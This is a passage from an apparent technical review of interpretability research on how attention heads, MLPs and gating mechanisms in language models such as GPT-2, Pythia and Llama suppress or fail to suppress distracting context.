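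The full circuit has 26 heads, which alone recover 87% of the average margin. Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. They also left the MLPs largely unexplained.

### Repetition triggers the suppression

GPT-2 small received no instruction in these experiments. The repeated name was always the wrong answer, so a general rule against repeated names would have been enough to answer correctly.

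Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. The S-inhibition heads then also attended to the second mention of the right name. The average margin fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model favoured the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

*Talking Heads* (2024) found the same kind of inhibition in a different task. The prompt lists some objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing object. The inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects and inhibited them. This mechanism has limited capacity, and the model failed as the number of objects grew.

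These heads suppress different tokens in different prompts, but they respond to repetition, and repeated tokens are only sometimes irrelevant. A stronger test of task-conditioned selection would give the model the same sentence with two different instructions, one to name the giver and one to name the recipient.

### Splitting heads into directions

Newer work examines which signals make a head read one token and not another. A singular value decomposition splits a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, each with a strength σₖ. The attention score from position i to position j is then

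score = Σₖ σₖ · (xᵢ · uₖ) · (vₖ · xⱼ)

Each pair acts as a channel, which contributes only if the vector at i has a component along uₖ and the vector at j has a component along vₖ. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) adds the condition that the OV part must also have a strong direction that matches the vector at j. A distractor can therefore stay at its own position if either match fails.

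In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) looked for the few signals from earlier components whose removal makes a head stop attending to a token. In GPT-2 small, the signals that reached name mover 9.9 depended on the order of the names. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the repeated name comes first. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the matching feature at "to", and head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". When the repeated name comes second, as "John" does in the earlier example, the signals are more general cues about sentence structure.

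Franco and colleagues describe head 8.6 as suppressing "Jack", but the match they report would raise the score of "Kelly". The softmax makes raising one token's score hard to distinguish from lowering another's. In the example where both names score 2, "Mary" gets 0.88 of the attention whether its score rises to 4 or the score of "John" falls to 0. An inhibition head may therefore work by making the useful token a better match.

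A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so they are only suggestive. The descriptions passed a statistical test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The circuits in Pythia-160M varied more with the sentence's wording than with the order of the names, so the details differ even between small models.

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) used the same kind of decomposition to test whether a head has a single function. When only about 9% of the directions in GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs were kept, accuracy on the name task fell from 79% to 70%. In name mover head 9.6, one direction separated names from actions, another responded strongly to names, and a third marked the first token of the text.

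Removing a whole head can therefore disrupt several functions at once, and we cannot tell from the resulting errors which one mattered. Ahmad and colleagues tested only GPT-2 small and acknowledge that their method does not fully establish what each direction causes.

### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the logit of the name they attend to, and called them negative name movers. In the example sentence, these heads lower the logit of "Mary", the right answer, but not enough to change the prediction.

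McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained this behaviour by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love". Head 10.7 uses this prediction as its query and attends back to "love" in the prompt. It then writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights fit this account. McDougall and colleagues used the output direction of a predicted token as the query, and the head's best match was the same token for 95.72% of the vocabulary. When the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most for 84.70% of the vocabulary.

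They then measured how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains. One edit replaced the head's direct output with its average. Another kept only what the head read from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. The share explained is

1 − D_kept / D_average

where each D measures how far an edit moves the model's predictions from the original. If the average moves them by 0.100 and the partial edit by 0.023, copy suppression explains 77%. The measured share was 76.9%.

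The partial edit is somewhat lenient because it keeps the head's attention to strongly predicted tokens, whatever caused that attention. A stricter edit of the queries explained less. McDougall and colleagues also do not explain exactly when or how strongly the head acts.

Copy suppression is a form of cancellation because the head opposes a prediction already in the residual stream. In the invented example of cancellation, the opposing write stayed at −2.5 however strong the distractor was. Copy suppression is more flexible because the negative heads attend more to a name when the name mover heads predict it.

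Head 10.7 suppresses predictions that repeat an earlier token, and nothing in this mechanism distinguishes a distractor from the answer. It suppresses "love" when that prediction is wrong, but it also suppresses "Mary" when that is the right answer. It even opposes copying in repeated sequences of random tokens, where there is no sentence to interpret.

Copy suppression improves the model's predictions on average, possibly because it reduces overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, whereas most heads make it more so. But in small models trained to sort lists, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a suppressing head with similar weights that slightly increased confidence. That head worked in parallel with the copying head, so it could not respond to the copying head's output.

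### Why removing the copying heads changes so little

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the margin fell by only 5%. Copy suppression explains part of why the drop was so small. Suppose the name movers add 4 to the logit of "Mary", which causes the negative heads to subtract 1. Removing the name movers also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 4.

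McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads. Much of the rest comes from backup heads, which normally attend less to a name that the name movers already predict. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to that name more and copy it.

The negative heads also compensate for each other. Once head 10.7 has lowered a token's logit, head 11.10 has less to suppress, so if researchers remove 10.7, head 11.10 suppresses the token more.

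### Copying develops before suppression

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed the name task through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints. For a period early in training, the models favored the repeated name. At the low point, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, even though it was getting better at predicting text in general.

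At that stage, some heads were already copying the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with their average outputs on sentences without a repeated name raised the margin by 0.29 to 0.80 in the three official models. The head that would later suppress the name most strongly was still almost inactive.

Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted that head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. The table shows the results, and its last column gives the fraction of the gap between the early and final margins that the transplant closed.

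| Parameters | Head | Attention to second mention, low point → end | Early margin | Margin with transplant | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 8.9 | 0.009 → 0.934 | −0.75 | +0.85 | 35% |
| 410 million | 12.12 | 0.062 → 0.336 | −0.70 | +1.88 | 68% |
| 1 billion | 11.0 | 0.014 → 0.527 | −0.54 | +0.98 | 41% |

These heads may combine cancellation with non-routing. In the final models, they write against the repeated name, which is cancellation. But they also attend from the last word to the second mention, as S-inhibition heads do, and the transplant lets later heads respond to the change.

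*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a case without this ambiguity. Its model has one layer with two heads, so neither head can redirect a later one. One head adds signals and the other suppresses the wrong name.

McDougall and colleagues suggested that copy suppression may develop to correct a model's tendency to copy too readily. In Pythia, copying develops before suppression, which fits this idea, but Dahiya and Blondin note that this order does not show why copying comes first. They found related reversals in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, in GPT-2 and in OLMo, but their detailed account of copying and suppressing heads covers only the three Pythia models in the table.

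### When memory and context conflict

A prompt can also contradict what a model learned in training. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the answer given in the prompt (here "Google") over the one learned in training ("Apple") on 96% of 10,000 prompts.

Some heads nevertheless pushed the output towards the fact, mainly by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit. They hardly raised the logit of "Apple". *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), which describes the same experiment, attributes almost 70% of the push against the false answer to the copy-suppression heads, 10.7 and 11.10. The apparent preference for memory is therefore largely the same fixed mechanism that suppresses "Mary" in the name task.

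*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) separated "memory heads" from "context heads" in the larger GPT-2 XL. When the prompt contained one passage that agreed with the model's memory and one that contradicted it, the model gave the remembered answer 97.6% of the time, but it copied that answer from the agreeing passage instead of retrieving it from the subject.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment by Ortu and colleagues. Only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts met the original requirement that the model predict the fact without the false sentence. After correcting the data, they confirmed the main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B.

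In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads were much less specialised. One head strongly favoured the false answer, while several heads supported the factual one. Ortu and colleagues had strengthened the factual answer by increasing a few heads' attention to the false answer. Dotsinski and colleagues found that this intervention did not work for topics that were rare in the original data, and that its effect varied with the model, the wording and the task.

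They also changed the opening word to others such as "Verify", or turned the second sentence into a question. The logit of the false answer fell markedly, so the original result depended partly on the prompt being set up as a repeated sentence to complete. Changing the opening word is close to changing the instruction, but a lower logit does not show whether a head suppressed the answer or copied it less.

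According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2025 that "memory heads" and "context heads" can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Changing a single head may therefore not reliably steer a model towards either memory or context.

Suppression can also begin before the answer position. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) compares entities named in text with entities shown in images. For entities in text, early attention to the context suppresses later MLPs at the entity's tokens, which would otherwise promote the memorised answer. Blocking the flow of context to those tokens made the model favour the memorised answer much more.

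Unlike copy suppression, this mechanism weakens the competing answer where it would first form, so it resembles attenuation or even removal. It also depends on the context, because the same MLPs promote the memorised answer when no conflicting text is present. Blocking attention cannot show whether an instruction to trust or ignore the context could control this mechanism.

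## How does irrelevant context change a model's answer?

A language model should complete both "The capital of Germany is" and "Computers are useful. The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The extra sentence in the second prompt makes "Computers" more likely as the next word and lowers the logit of "Berlin". Experiments suggest that these two effects have partly different causes.

### Words already in the prompt

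*Llama See, Llama Do* calls the first effect contextual entrainment. A token that has already appeared in the prompt gets a higher logit, even if it has nothing to do with the question. The experiments used 15 types of simple fact, such as capitals and the colours of fruit. Five models completed a sentence about one fact, given either alone or after a fact of the same type, a fact of another type, or a single random word.

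The table gives average logits for Llama-3.1-8B, first without the added text and then with it. The "earlier word" is either the answer in the added fact, such as "Ottawa" in a sentence about Canada, or the random word.

| Added text | Logit of the earlier word | Logit of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact of the same type | 8.94 → 13.02 | 16.72 → 17.47 |
| Fact of another type | 3.05 → 7.96 | 16.68 → 15.45 |
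| Random word | 3.19 → 7.19 | 16.69 → 15.52 |

The usual induction-head mechanism cannot explain the last row, because a single random word provides no earlier copy of the current token to match. Meaning still affects the size of the effect, since false statements raised the logit of their last word more than true ones did.

These increases rarely produce a wrong answer by themselves. After a fact of another type, the average probability of the earlier word rose about thirtyfold, but only to 0.25%.

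### Finding the heads by switching them off

To find the heads responsible, the researchers gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a switch that multiplies its output by 1 or 0. Gradient descent cannot adjust a switch with only two settings, so it instead adjusts the probability that each switch is on. At every training step, the method samples a setting for all the switches, then treats them as continuous when it computes the gradient. This is called differentiable masking. Training minimises

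(logit of earlier word − logit of correct answer) + λ × (share of heads switched off)

where λ sets the penalty for switching off heads. Because the search tests heads together, it can find heads that compensate for one another, which ablating one head at a time might miss.

The search selected 36 heads for capitals. When the prompt included another country's capital, the correct answer's logit was 7.69 above that capital's. Switching off the 36 heads increased the gap to 13.20. With no added text and all heads on, the gap was only 10.76, so the intervention does more than undo the effect of the context. The correct capital ranked first in every condition, so this experiment measures the size of the gap rather than how often the model chooses the distractor. Switching off the heads lowered accuracy on simple spelling and translation tasks by about 3 points at most.

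### Does each kind of fact have its own heads?

Searches for different types of fact selected different heads, but this is weak evidence that the heads are specialised, because repeated searches on the same facts also differed. Separate searches for the 15 types of fact selected between 30 and 110 heads each, and *Llama See, Llama Do* concludes that the heads are specific to the type of fact. Five repeats of the search for capitals selected between 60 and 96 heads each, and any two repeats shared only 32 to 55% of the heads that either had selected.

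Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this by applying heads found with one kind of fact to others. They used 19 kinds in four families, such as attributes and categories, again with Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt put a true fact before a parallel question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They kept the roughly three quarters of prompts where the model favoured the right answer without the added fact, and where that fact lowered the margin over the distractor by at least 0.5. They then selected 80 heads per search and measured

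recovery = (margin with heads off − margin with heads on) / (margin lost to the added fact)

If the added fact lowers the margin from 10 to 6, and switching off the heads raises it to 9, the recovery is 3/4 = 0.75.

| Facts used to find the heads | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| All 19 kinds | 1.46 |
| One family | 1.31 |
| One kind | 1.40 |
| One family, excluding heads from the search on all kinds | 0.96 |

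Most of the heads seem to be shared across kinds of fact. Of the 80 heads from the joint search, 75 also appeared in at least one search on a single kind of fact. Heads that such searches rarely selected had a recovery of only 0.08. Some specialisation remains, however. Heads found with a given kind of fact beat the average for that kind by 0.51, while heads found with another kind from the same family beat it by only 0.07.

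Zheng and Shi also found that switching off the jointly selected heads did less harm to ordinary completions than switching off heads selected for one kind of fact. A search on one kind of fact may pick up heads that help the model recall those facts.

### Does entrainment cause the wrong answers?

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the study of contextual entrainment from single words to sentences, testing 26 models from seven families. One prompt states that Paris is part of France, then asks which country Tokyo is in. They measured how much adding the statement raises the average log-probability per token of that same statement as the answer. In six models, the average increase was 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely.

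This measure probably includes induction as well as entrainment, because each token is scored after the earlier tokens of the same sentence. By the time the model reaches "France", it has already seen "Paris is part of" twice.

Larger models usually repeated the context less. Across Qwen3 models, for example, the increase for opinion statements fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. But the increase for false statements about the subject of the question grew slightly with size.

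Liu and Chu then used differentiable masking on 16 kinds of fact. For each model, they also defined a shared set of the heads that at least half of the 16 searches had switched off. Each set contains 2 to 4% of the model's heads. The table gives averages over six models.

| Heads switched off | Increase for the repeated sentence | Accuracy without added fact (%) | Accuracy with added fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
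| None | 2.02 | 77.5 | 60.7 |
| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4 | 58.8 |
| Heads for that kind of fact | 0.05 | 70.7 | 62.1 |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2 | 64.5 |

The added fact lowered accuracy by 16.8 points. Eliminating nearly all the entrainment recovered only 1.4 of those points, while switching off the shared heads, which halved the entrainment, recovered 3.8. Switching off heads also does some damage, so these figures understate the benefit of reducing entrainment. Even so, the small gains suggest that models do not go wrong mainly because the distractor becomes more likely. The added fact may also separately weaken support for the correct answer.

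### Five kinds of context

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study that loss of support in *The Intrusion Pathway*. They distinguish five kinds of context by their relation to the question. The table shows how each kind changes the logit of "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is".

| Kind of context | Change in the logit of "Berlin" | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Golden (contains the answer) | +4.8 | Germany's capital city is Berlin. |
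| Related (same kind of fact, other subject) | +1.8 | The capital of France is Paris. |
| Random (a single word) | −0.2 | Calculator. |
| Irrelevant, short | −1.1 | Computers are useful. |
| Irrelevant, longer | −2.3 | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. |
| Counterfactual (gives a wrong answer) | −2.6 | The capital of Germany is Munich. |

The longer irrelevant sentence costs "Berlin" almost as much as the false claim about Munich, although it doesn't suggest another answer.

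A lower logit does not always mean a less likely answer, because other logits may fall too. Over the whole set of facts, a short irrelevant text lowered the correct answer's logit in Llama-3.1-8B by 1.45, but lowered its lead over the strongest competitor by only 0.28. With an irrelevant paragraph of about 100 tokens, the logit fell by 1.88 and the lead by 1.20. In Qwen2.5-7B, the short text raised the correct answer's logit by about 0.5.

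### What stays intact and what gets copied

There is no sign that the irrelevant text removes or weakens what the model knows about Germany. MLPs at a subject's tokens add associated information to the subject's vector. Kukreja and colleagues measured how far these MLPs' outputs pointed towards words associated with that subject rather than another. Irrelevant text hardly changed this measure, although it covers only selected associations. The models also continued to rely on these MLPs. Cancelling their early outputs lowered the correct logit by 3.10 to 5.46 across five models without irrelevant text, and by 3.05 to 4.60 with it.

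MLPs enrich the irrelevant words in the same way, so the vector for "Computers" also gains associated information. Some attention heads then copy "Computers" to the last position, where the answer forms. Kukreja and colleagues showed this by replacing the content a head read at one word with another word's, while holding the attention weights fixed. The head's output shifted towards the new word. When they removed the earlier match that an induction head needs, 7 to 26% of the copying remained, and they call this remainder parroting.

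Copying from the irrelevant text explains why "Computers" becomes more likely, but apparently not why the logit of the correct answer, "Berlin", falls. Blocking eight copying heads from attending to that text changed the correct answer's logit by between −0.01 and +0.11.

The middle-layer heads that retrieve answers from the context also seem to work properly. They give 19 to 27% of their attention to the answer when the prompt states it, but only about 1% to unrelated text. They therefore carry little of the distractor to the last position (non-routing), but "Berlin" still loses support.

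### Restoring what heads write and blocking what they read

Kukreja and colleagues next tested all the attention heads in the middle third of the network. In one intervention, they left the irrelevant text in the prompt but replaced the heads' output at the last position with their output there when the prompt contains only the question. This reversed 41 to 90% of the drop in the logit in four of the five models. In Llama, where the irrelevant paragraph had lowered the logit by 1.88, the intervention restored about 1.0.

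The other intervention blocked the same heads from attending from the last position to the irrelevant text. This raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17, so most of the harmful change in the heads' outputs does not come from attending directly to that text.

Qwen is the exception. The irrelevant short text had raised the model's logit for the correct answer, and restoring the heads' outputs removed 72% of that gain. Restoring them had no clear effect with the irrelevant paragraph.

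Restoring the outputs also discards useful information. When the added text stated the answer, this intervention removed 33% of the text's benefit in Qwen and 45 to 87% in the other four models. The intervention moves the model back towards the answer it would give without context, whether or not the context helps.

### Intrusion heads

To find a more selective target, Kukreja and colleagues scored every head by

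average of a × max(0, d₀ − d₁)

where a is the head's attention from the last position to the irrelevant text, and d₀ and d₁ are its direct contributions to the correct answer without and with that text. If a head gives the text 30% of its attention and its contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.3, it scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

The score selects heads whose support for the correct answer falls, so the fall itself is expected. But the score doesn't show where the fall comes from, or whether the heads also promote the distractor. To find out, Kukreja and colleagues split each head's output into the part that comes from the irrelevant text and the part that comes from everything else. They did this for 20 intrusion heads per model, after excluding the heads that respond most strongly to useful context.

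The table gives the change in the heads' total contribution when a short irrelevant text precedes the question. The scales differ between models, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Correct answer, total | Part read from irrelevant text | Distractor, total | Part read from irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.29 | +0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.28 | +0.09 |
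| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | +2.32 | +2.19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | +2.21 | +1.51 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | +7.08 | +5.22 |

When the irrelevant sentence "Computers are useful" is added to the prompt, "Berlin" loses support because the attention heads contribute less from the question, including its last token. The information these heads read from the added sentence promotes "Computers" but has almost no direct effect on "Berlin", so it does not cancel that answer's support.

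In Llama and Mistral, nearly all the attention the heads gave to the irrelevant text came from the marker at the start of the text, not from the question. In these two models, a change in the vectors the heads read probably explains more of the drop in their contribution than reduced attention to the question does.

The drop in support for the correct answer may also have little to do with the text being about computers. When Kukreja and colleagues compared the irrelevant text with neutral filler of the same length, much of the difference in support for the correct answer disappeared. The irrelevant text still reduced support more than the filler did in Qwen and GPT-2 XL with the long paragraph. In many cases, then, much of the drop may come from having any text before the question. The irrelevant text still increased support for the distractor in this comparison, as one would expect if the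 models were copying it.

None of the top 20 intrusion heads in Llama is among the 36 entrainment heads for capitals. The two sets are therefore different, but this doesn't show that they exclude each other, because chance alone would give an overlap of only 0.7 heads. They also sit at different depths, with 17 of the 20 intrusion heads in the last third of the network, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

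### Masking ten heads

Blocking an intrusion head's attention to the context does two things. It removes what the head reads there, and the softmax redistributes that attention to the remaining tokens. If P is the part of the output from the context, U is the rest, and a is the share of attention on the context, the output changes from

P + U to U / (1 − a)

as long as the vectors the head reads stay the same. With a = 0.3, the head's contribution from the question becomes about 1.43 times as large. The mask therefore combines imposed non-routing with amplification of the relevant information.

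Kukreja and colleagues used simple facts to select about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total. They then tested the mask, with the same heads, on four benchmarks that contain irrelevant material. GSM-IC, from Shi and colleagues, and GSM-DC, from Yang and colleagues, consist of arithmetic problems. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine two Wikipedia passages, and PubMedQA questions are about medical abstracts.

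Recovery is the share of the lost accuracy that an intervention restores. On GSM-IC, Mistral scored 66% on clean problems, 38% with an irrelevant sentence and 51% with the mask, so the mask recovered 13 of the 28 points lost, or 46%. The table gives averages over models.

| Benchmark | Mask on about 10 heads | Mask on 20 heads | Oracle replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
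| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

The larger mask does worse, probably because its 20 heads include some that also read useful context. An appendix lists the smaller mask's recovery on PubMedQA as 45.3%, which would reduce its overall average to about 52%. The mask's effect also varies within a benchmark. On HotpotQA, it raised Llama's accuracy from 18% to 47% with eight irrelevant paragraphs but left it at 44% with four.

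It is unclear why the mask helps this much. On the simple facts, masking ten heads raised the correct answer's logit in Llama by only 0.009 after a short irrelevant text and 0.015 after a paragraph. The benchmarks require longer answers and often contain distractors on the same topic, so the mask may help there in ways that the example about Germany does not show.

The oracle replacement takes the vector at the last position from a run without the distractors and inserts it into the distracted run, for every token the model generates. It requires a clean version of each prompt, so it is useful only for diagnosis. In three of the four models, the replacement happens at layer 30 of 32, so the inserted vector may already contain most of the clean run's answer. The high recovery shows that the damage is reversible at the replacement layer, but not where the damage began.

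### The cost to useful context

Kukreja and colleagues found that when the added text stated the answer, masking 20 intrusion heads hardly reduced the text's benefit. It lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.007 to 0.024, whereas masking heads that specialise in reading useful context lowered it by 0.075 to 0.189.

Masking the whole context did more harm when useful and irrelevant text appeared together, lowering the correct answer's probability in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Another mask covered only the irrelevant text, but someone had to specify where that text was. This method therefore doesn't solve the hard part of selection, which is determining what is relevant.

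An apparently irrelevant document can improve a model's accuracy. Adding one extra abstract raised Pythia's accuracy on PubMedQA from 62% to 66%, and applying the mask lowered it to 57%.

Most of the evidence for the mask comes from base models (those not yet trained to follow instructions) with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned version of Llama shares only six of the ten selected heads with the base model. Kukreja and colleagues tested the oracle replacement on that version and on models of up to 72 billion parameters, but did not report benchmark results for the mask on them.

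Instruction-tuned models may also lose less accuracy when given irrelevant context, which leaves less to recover. In Liu and Chu's experiments, adding a true fact about another subject lowered the base Llama's accuracy from 79.4% to 44.7%, but lowered the instruction-tuned version's accuracy only from 79.2% to 73.0%.

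## How far does attention explain the selection?

In many of the experiments so far, attention heads seemed to do the selecting. For example, the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small reduce other heads' attention to a repeated name. But when an irrelevant sentence lowers the logit of "Berlin", blocking heads from attending to that sentence reverses little of the drop, while restoring the heads' original outputs usually reverses much of it. Where a head attends therefore explains only part of the selection, and the formula for a head's output shows one reason why.

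### One weight for everything at a position

A head adds this weighted sum over positions to the residual stream:

o = Σₚ αₚ · W_O · W_V · xₚ

Here αₚ is the attention weight on position p, xₚ is the vector at that position, and W_V and W_O make up the OV part. An instruction can change αₚ but not the matrices. Because αₚ is a single number, it scales everything the head copies from a position by the same factor.

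Suppose a head copies both features from a position where the ink has strength 1 and the word has strength 3. An attention weight of 0.5 copies the ink at strength 0.5 and the word at 1.5, and a weight of 0.1 copies them at 0.1 and 0.3. The word stays three times as strong, so the head favours the word, "red," at any weight above zero. An OV part that copied only the ink would fix this, but the head could then no longer be used to read the word.

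Attention can separate two features when they are at different positions. In the text version of the Stroop task that Hou and colleagues used, the word and the colour label are separate tokens, so the same head could read one or the other. In an image, however, a patch covering part of a letter contains both the letter's shape and its colour.

Attention is more flexible in choosing where to read than in choosing what to copy. The score for a position is the dot product of a query and a key, and the instruction can change the query. If a key represents the ink as 1 and the word as 3, a query of (1, 0) gives a score of 1, which depends only on the ink, and a query of (0, 1) gives a score of 3, which depends only on the word. A head could use this to find the blue item in a list, regardless of which word is written there. But it would still copy every feature of that item that its OV circuit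 lets through.

### Separate heads for separate features

But a transformer has many heads that can copy different features. Suppose one head copies only the ink and another copies only the word. When the task is to name the ink, the ink head gives the position a weight of 0.9 and the word head gives it 0.05. The heads copy 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 of ink and 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 of word, so the margin is +0.75. When the task is to read the word, the weights swap and the margin is 0.05 − 2.7 = −2.65, which is also correct because a negative margin favors the word.

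The word head's attention weights sum to one, so the other 0.95 has to go somewhere. Many heads put spare attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. If the head copies almost nothing from that token, it has little effect when it attends there.

The argument about a single weight therefore applies only to a single head. But the reply depends on heads whose OV parts separate the features well. If the ink head also copied 40% of the word feature, it would add 1.08 to that feature (0.9 × 0.4 × 3), and the margin would fall to −0.33. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and represents far more features than that, so most features cannot have a head of their own.

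Mohapatra and Bassett studied heads that switched from one fact to another, but those facts were at different positions. A change in where the heads read could explain the switch without any separation of features. A direct test would need two features at one position and an instruction that makes one or the other relevant.

### What attention leaves to other parts

Unlike a single attention weight, an MLP can treat features at the same position differently. Llama, Qwen and many other models use a gated MLP:

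MLP(x) = W_down · (φ(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x))

The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and φ is usually φ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative. Each neuron multiplies two values computed from the same vector, so one value can depend on the task and the other on the distractor.

Suppose a neuron's gate reading is +4 when the task is to read the word and −4 when the task is to name the ink. Its other reading, the word's strength, is 3 in both tasks. Since φ(4) ≈ 3.93 and φ(−4) ≈ −0.07, multiplying by 3 gives activations of about 11.8 and −0.2. The neuron barely responds to the word in the second task even though the word is still at full strength, so this is non-reading. The gate has no effect on neighbouring neurons that read the ink.

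A gated neuron can also cancel the word. If the gate opens for ink naming and the neuron writes −0.212 times its activation along the word's direction, it writes −0.212 × 3.93 × 3 ≈ −2.5, which cancels five sixths of the word. The write doubles if the word's strength doubles, whereas the write in the earlier cancellation example was fixed.

An MLP's output can depend on the task only if the vector it reads contains information about the task. Attention usually has to bring that information there from the instruction's tokens, so whether an MLP reads a distractor may itself depend on attention.

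Normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block, has the same limit as an attention weight. It divides every feature by the same number, so it cannot change the ratio between them. For example, an unrelated feature of strength 9 would shrink the ink from 0.32 to 0.10 and the word from 0.95 to 0.31 in the next block's input, but the word would still be three times as strong as the ink. Normalisation helps suppress the word relative to the ink only after something else has amplified the ink.

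Attention can also pass on a selection that happened earlier. Suppose the network has already weakened the word to 0.6 at its source and left the ink at 1. A head that copies both features with a weight of 0.5 then carries over 0.5 of ink and 0.3 of word. The answer is correct, even though the head may attend identically under both instructions.

Selection also does not require attention. Mante and colleagues, among others, trained recurrent networks that had no attention heads. In Falcon-H1, which combines attention with recurrent layers, the influence of one component on another also changed with the task.

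### Giving each feature its own gate

Some networks have gates that the instruction or context controls directly. The standard form is feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM:

hₖ′ = γₖ(c) · hₖ + βₖ(c)

Here c is the context, hₖ is one entry of the activation vector, and the network computes a multiplier γₖ and a shift βₖ for each entry. If the ink and the word each had their own entry, multiplying the ink by 1 and the word by 0.1 would leave strengths of 1 and 0.3. An attention weight cannot scale them separately within one head. But most features are spread over many entries, so even FiLM may not be able to scale one feature without affecting others.

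Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, applied gates to changes in a model's weights. They kept each original weight matrix W frozen and trained several small additions ΔW_g, one for each kind of evidence, such as the meaning of a scene or its visual appearance. The instruction I sets a gate s_g between 0 and 1 for each addition:

W′ = W + Σ_g s_g(I) · ΔW_g

The researchers measured how strongly the model's predictions responded to small changes in the gates. "Core" evidence is relevant to the task, while "spurious" evidence only correlates with the answer, as a poster's colours may correlate with the film's genre.

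| Instruction | Sensitivity to core gates | Sensitivity to spurious gates |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on core evidence | 0.184 | 0.071 |
| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| Ignore core evidence | 0.069 | 0.153 |

The instruction changed which gates mattered. Training had encouraged this, because when an example emphasised spurious evidence, its target label was derived from that evidence. The gates also scale only the trained additions to the frozen model, so closing one does not stop the frozen model from using the distractor.

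How much a gate changes is a poor guide to how much it affects the prediction. On film posters and plots, the spurious gates changed more between instructions than the core gates did (0.47 against 0.42), but the predictions were less sensitive to the spurious gates (0.07 against 0.18).

Delanois, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Context is All You Need*, propose CONTXT, which moves an activation h towards or away from a stored context vector c:

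h̃ = h + α(c − h) = (1 − α)h + αc

They describe this as a combination of multiplication and addition. But the second form of the equation shows that the multiplication scales all features alike, so CONTXT does not gate individual features. Any selection must come from the added vector and from how later layers respond to it.

In one example, an image classifier labelled a cow on a beach as a French bulldog. Adding the average activation for farm pictures (c_farm) and subtracting the average for beach pictures (c_beach) corrected the label. With strengths of 0.5 and −0.5, the multiplier is 1, so the edit only adds 0.5(c_farm − c_beach). This edit is the same for every image, however much beach it shows, so subtracting the beach vector only resembles cancellation.

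Delanois and colleagues' best settings raised average accuracy by about 10% across two image datasets. They found those settings in a sweep scored on test images, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. Someone also has to specify which context to add and which to subtract, whereas a language model has to infer this from the instruction.

### Steering heads towards the relevant document

If too little attention to the relevant text causes distraction, increasing that attention should improve the answers. Zhu, Li and colleagues tested this in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025), using questions with 20 documents, only one of which was labelled as containing the answer. They ranked the 672 attention heads of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by how much attention each gave to that document as the model wrote its answer. Only 37 heads gave it more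 than 10% of their attention.

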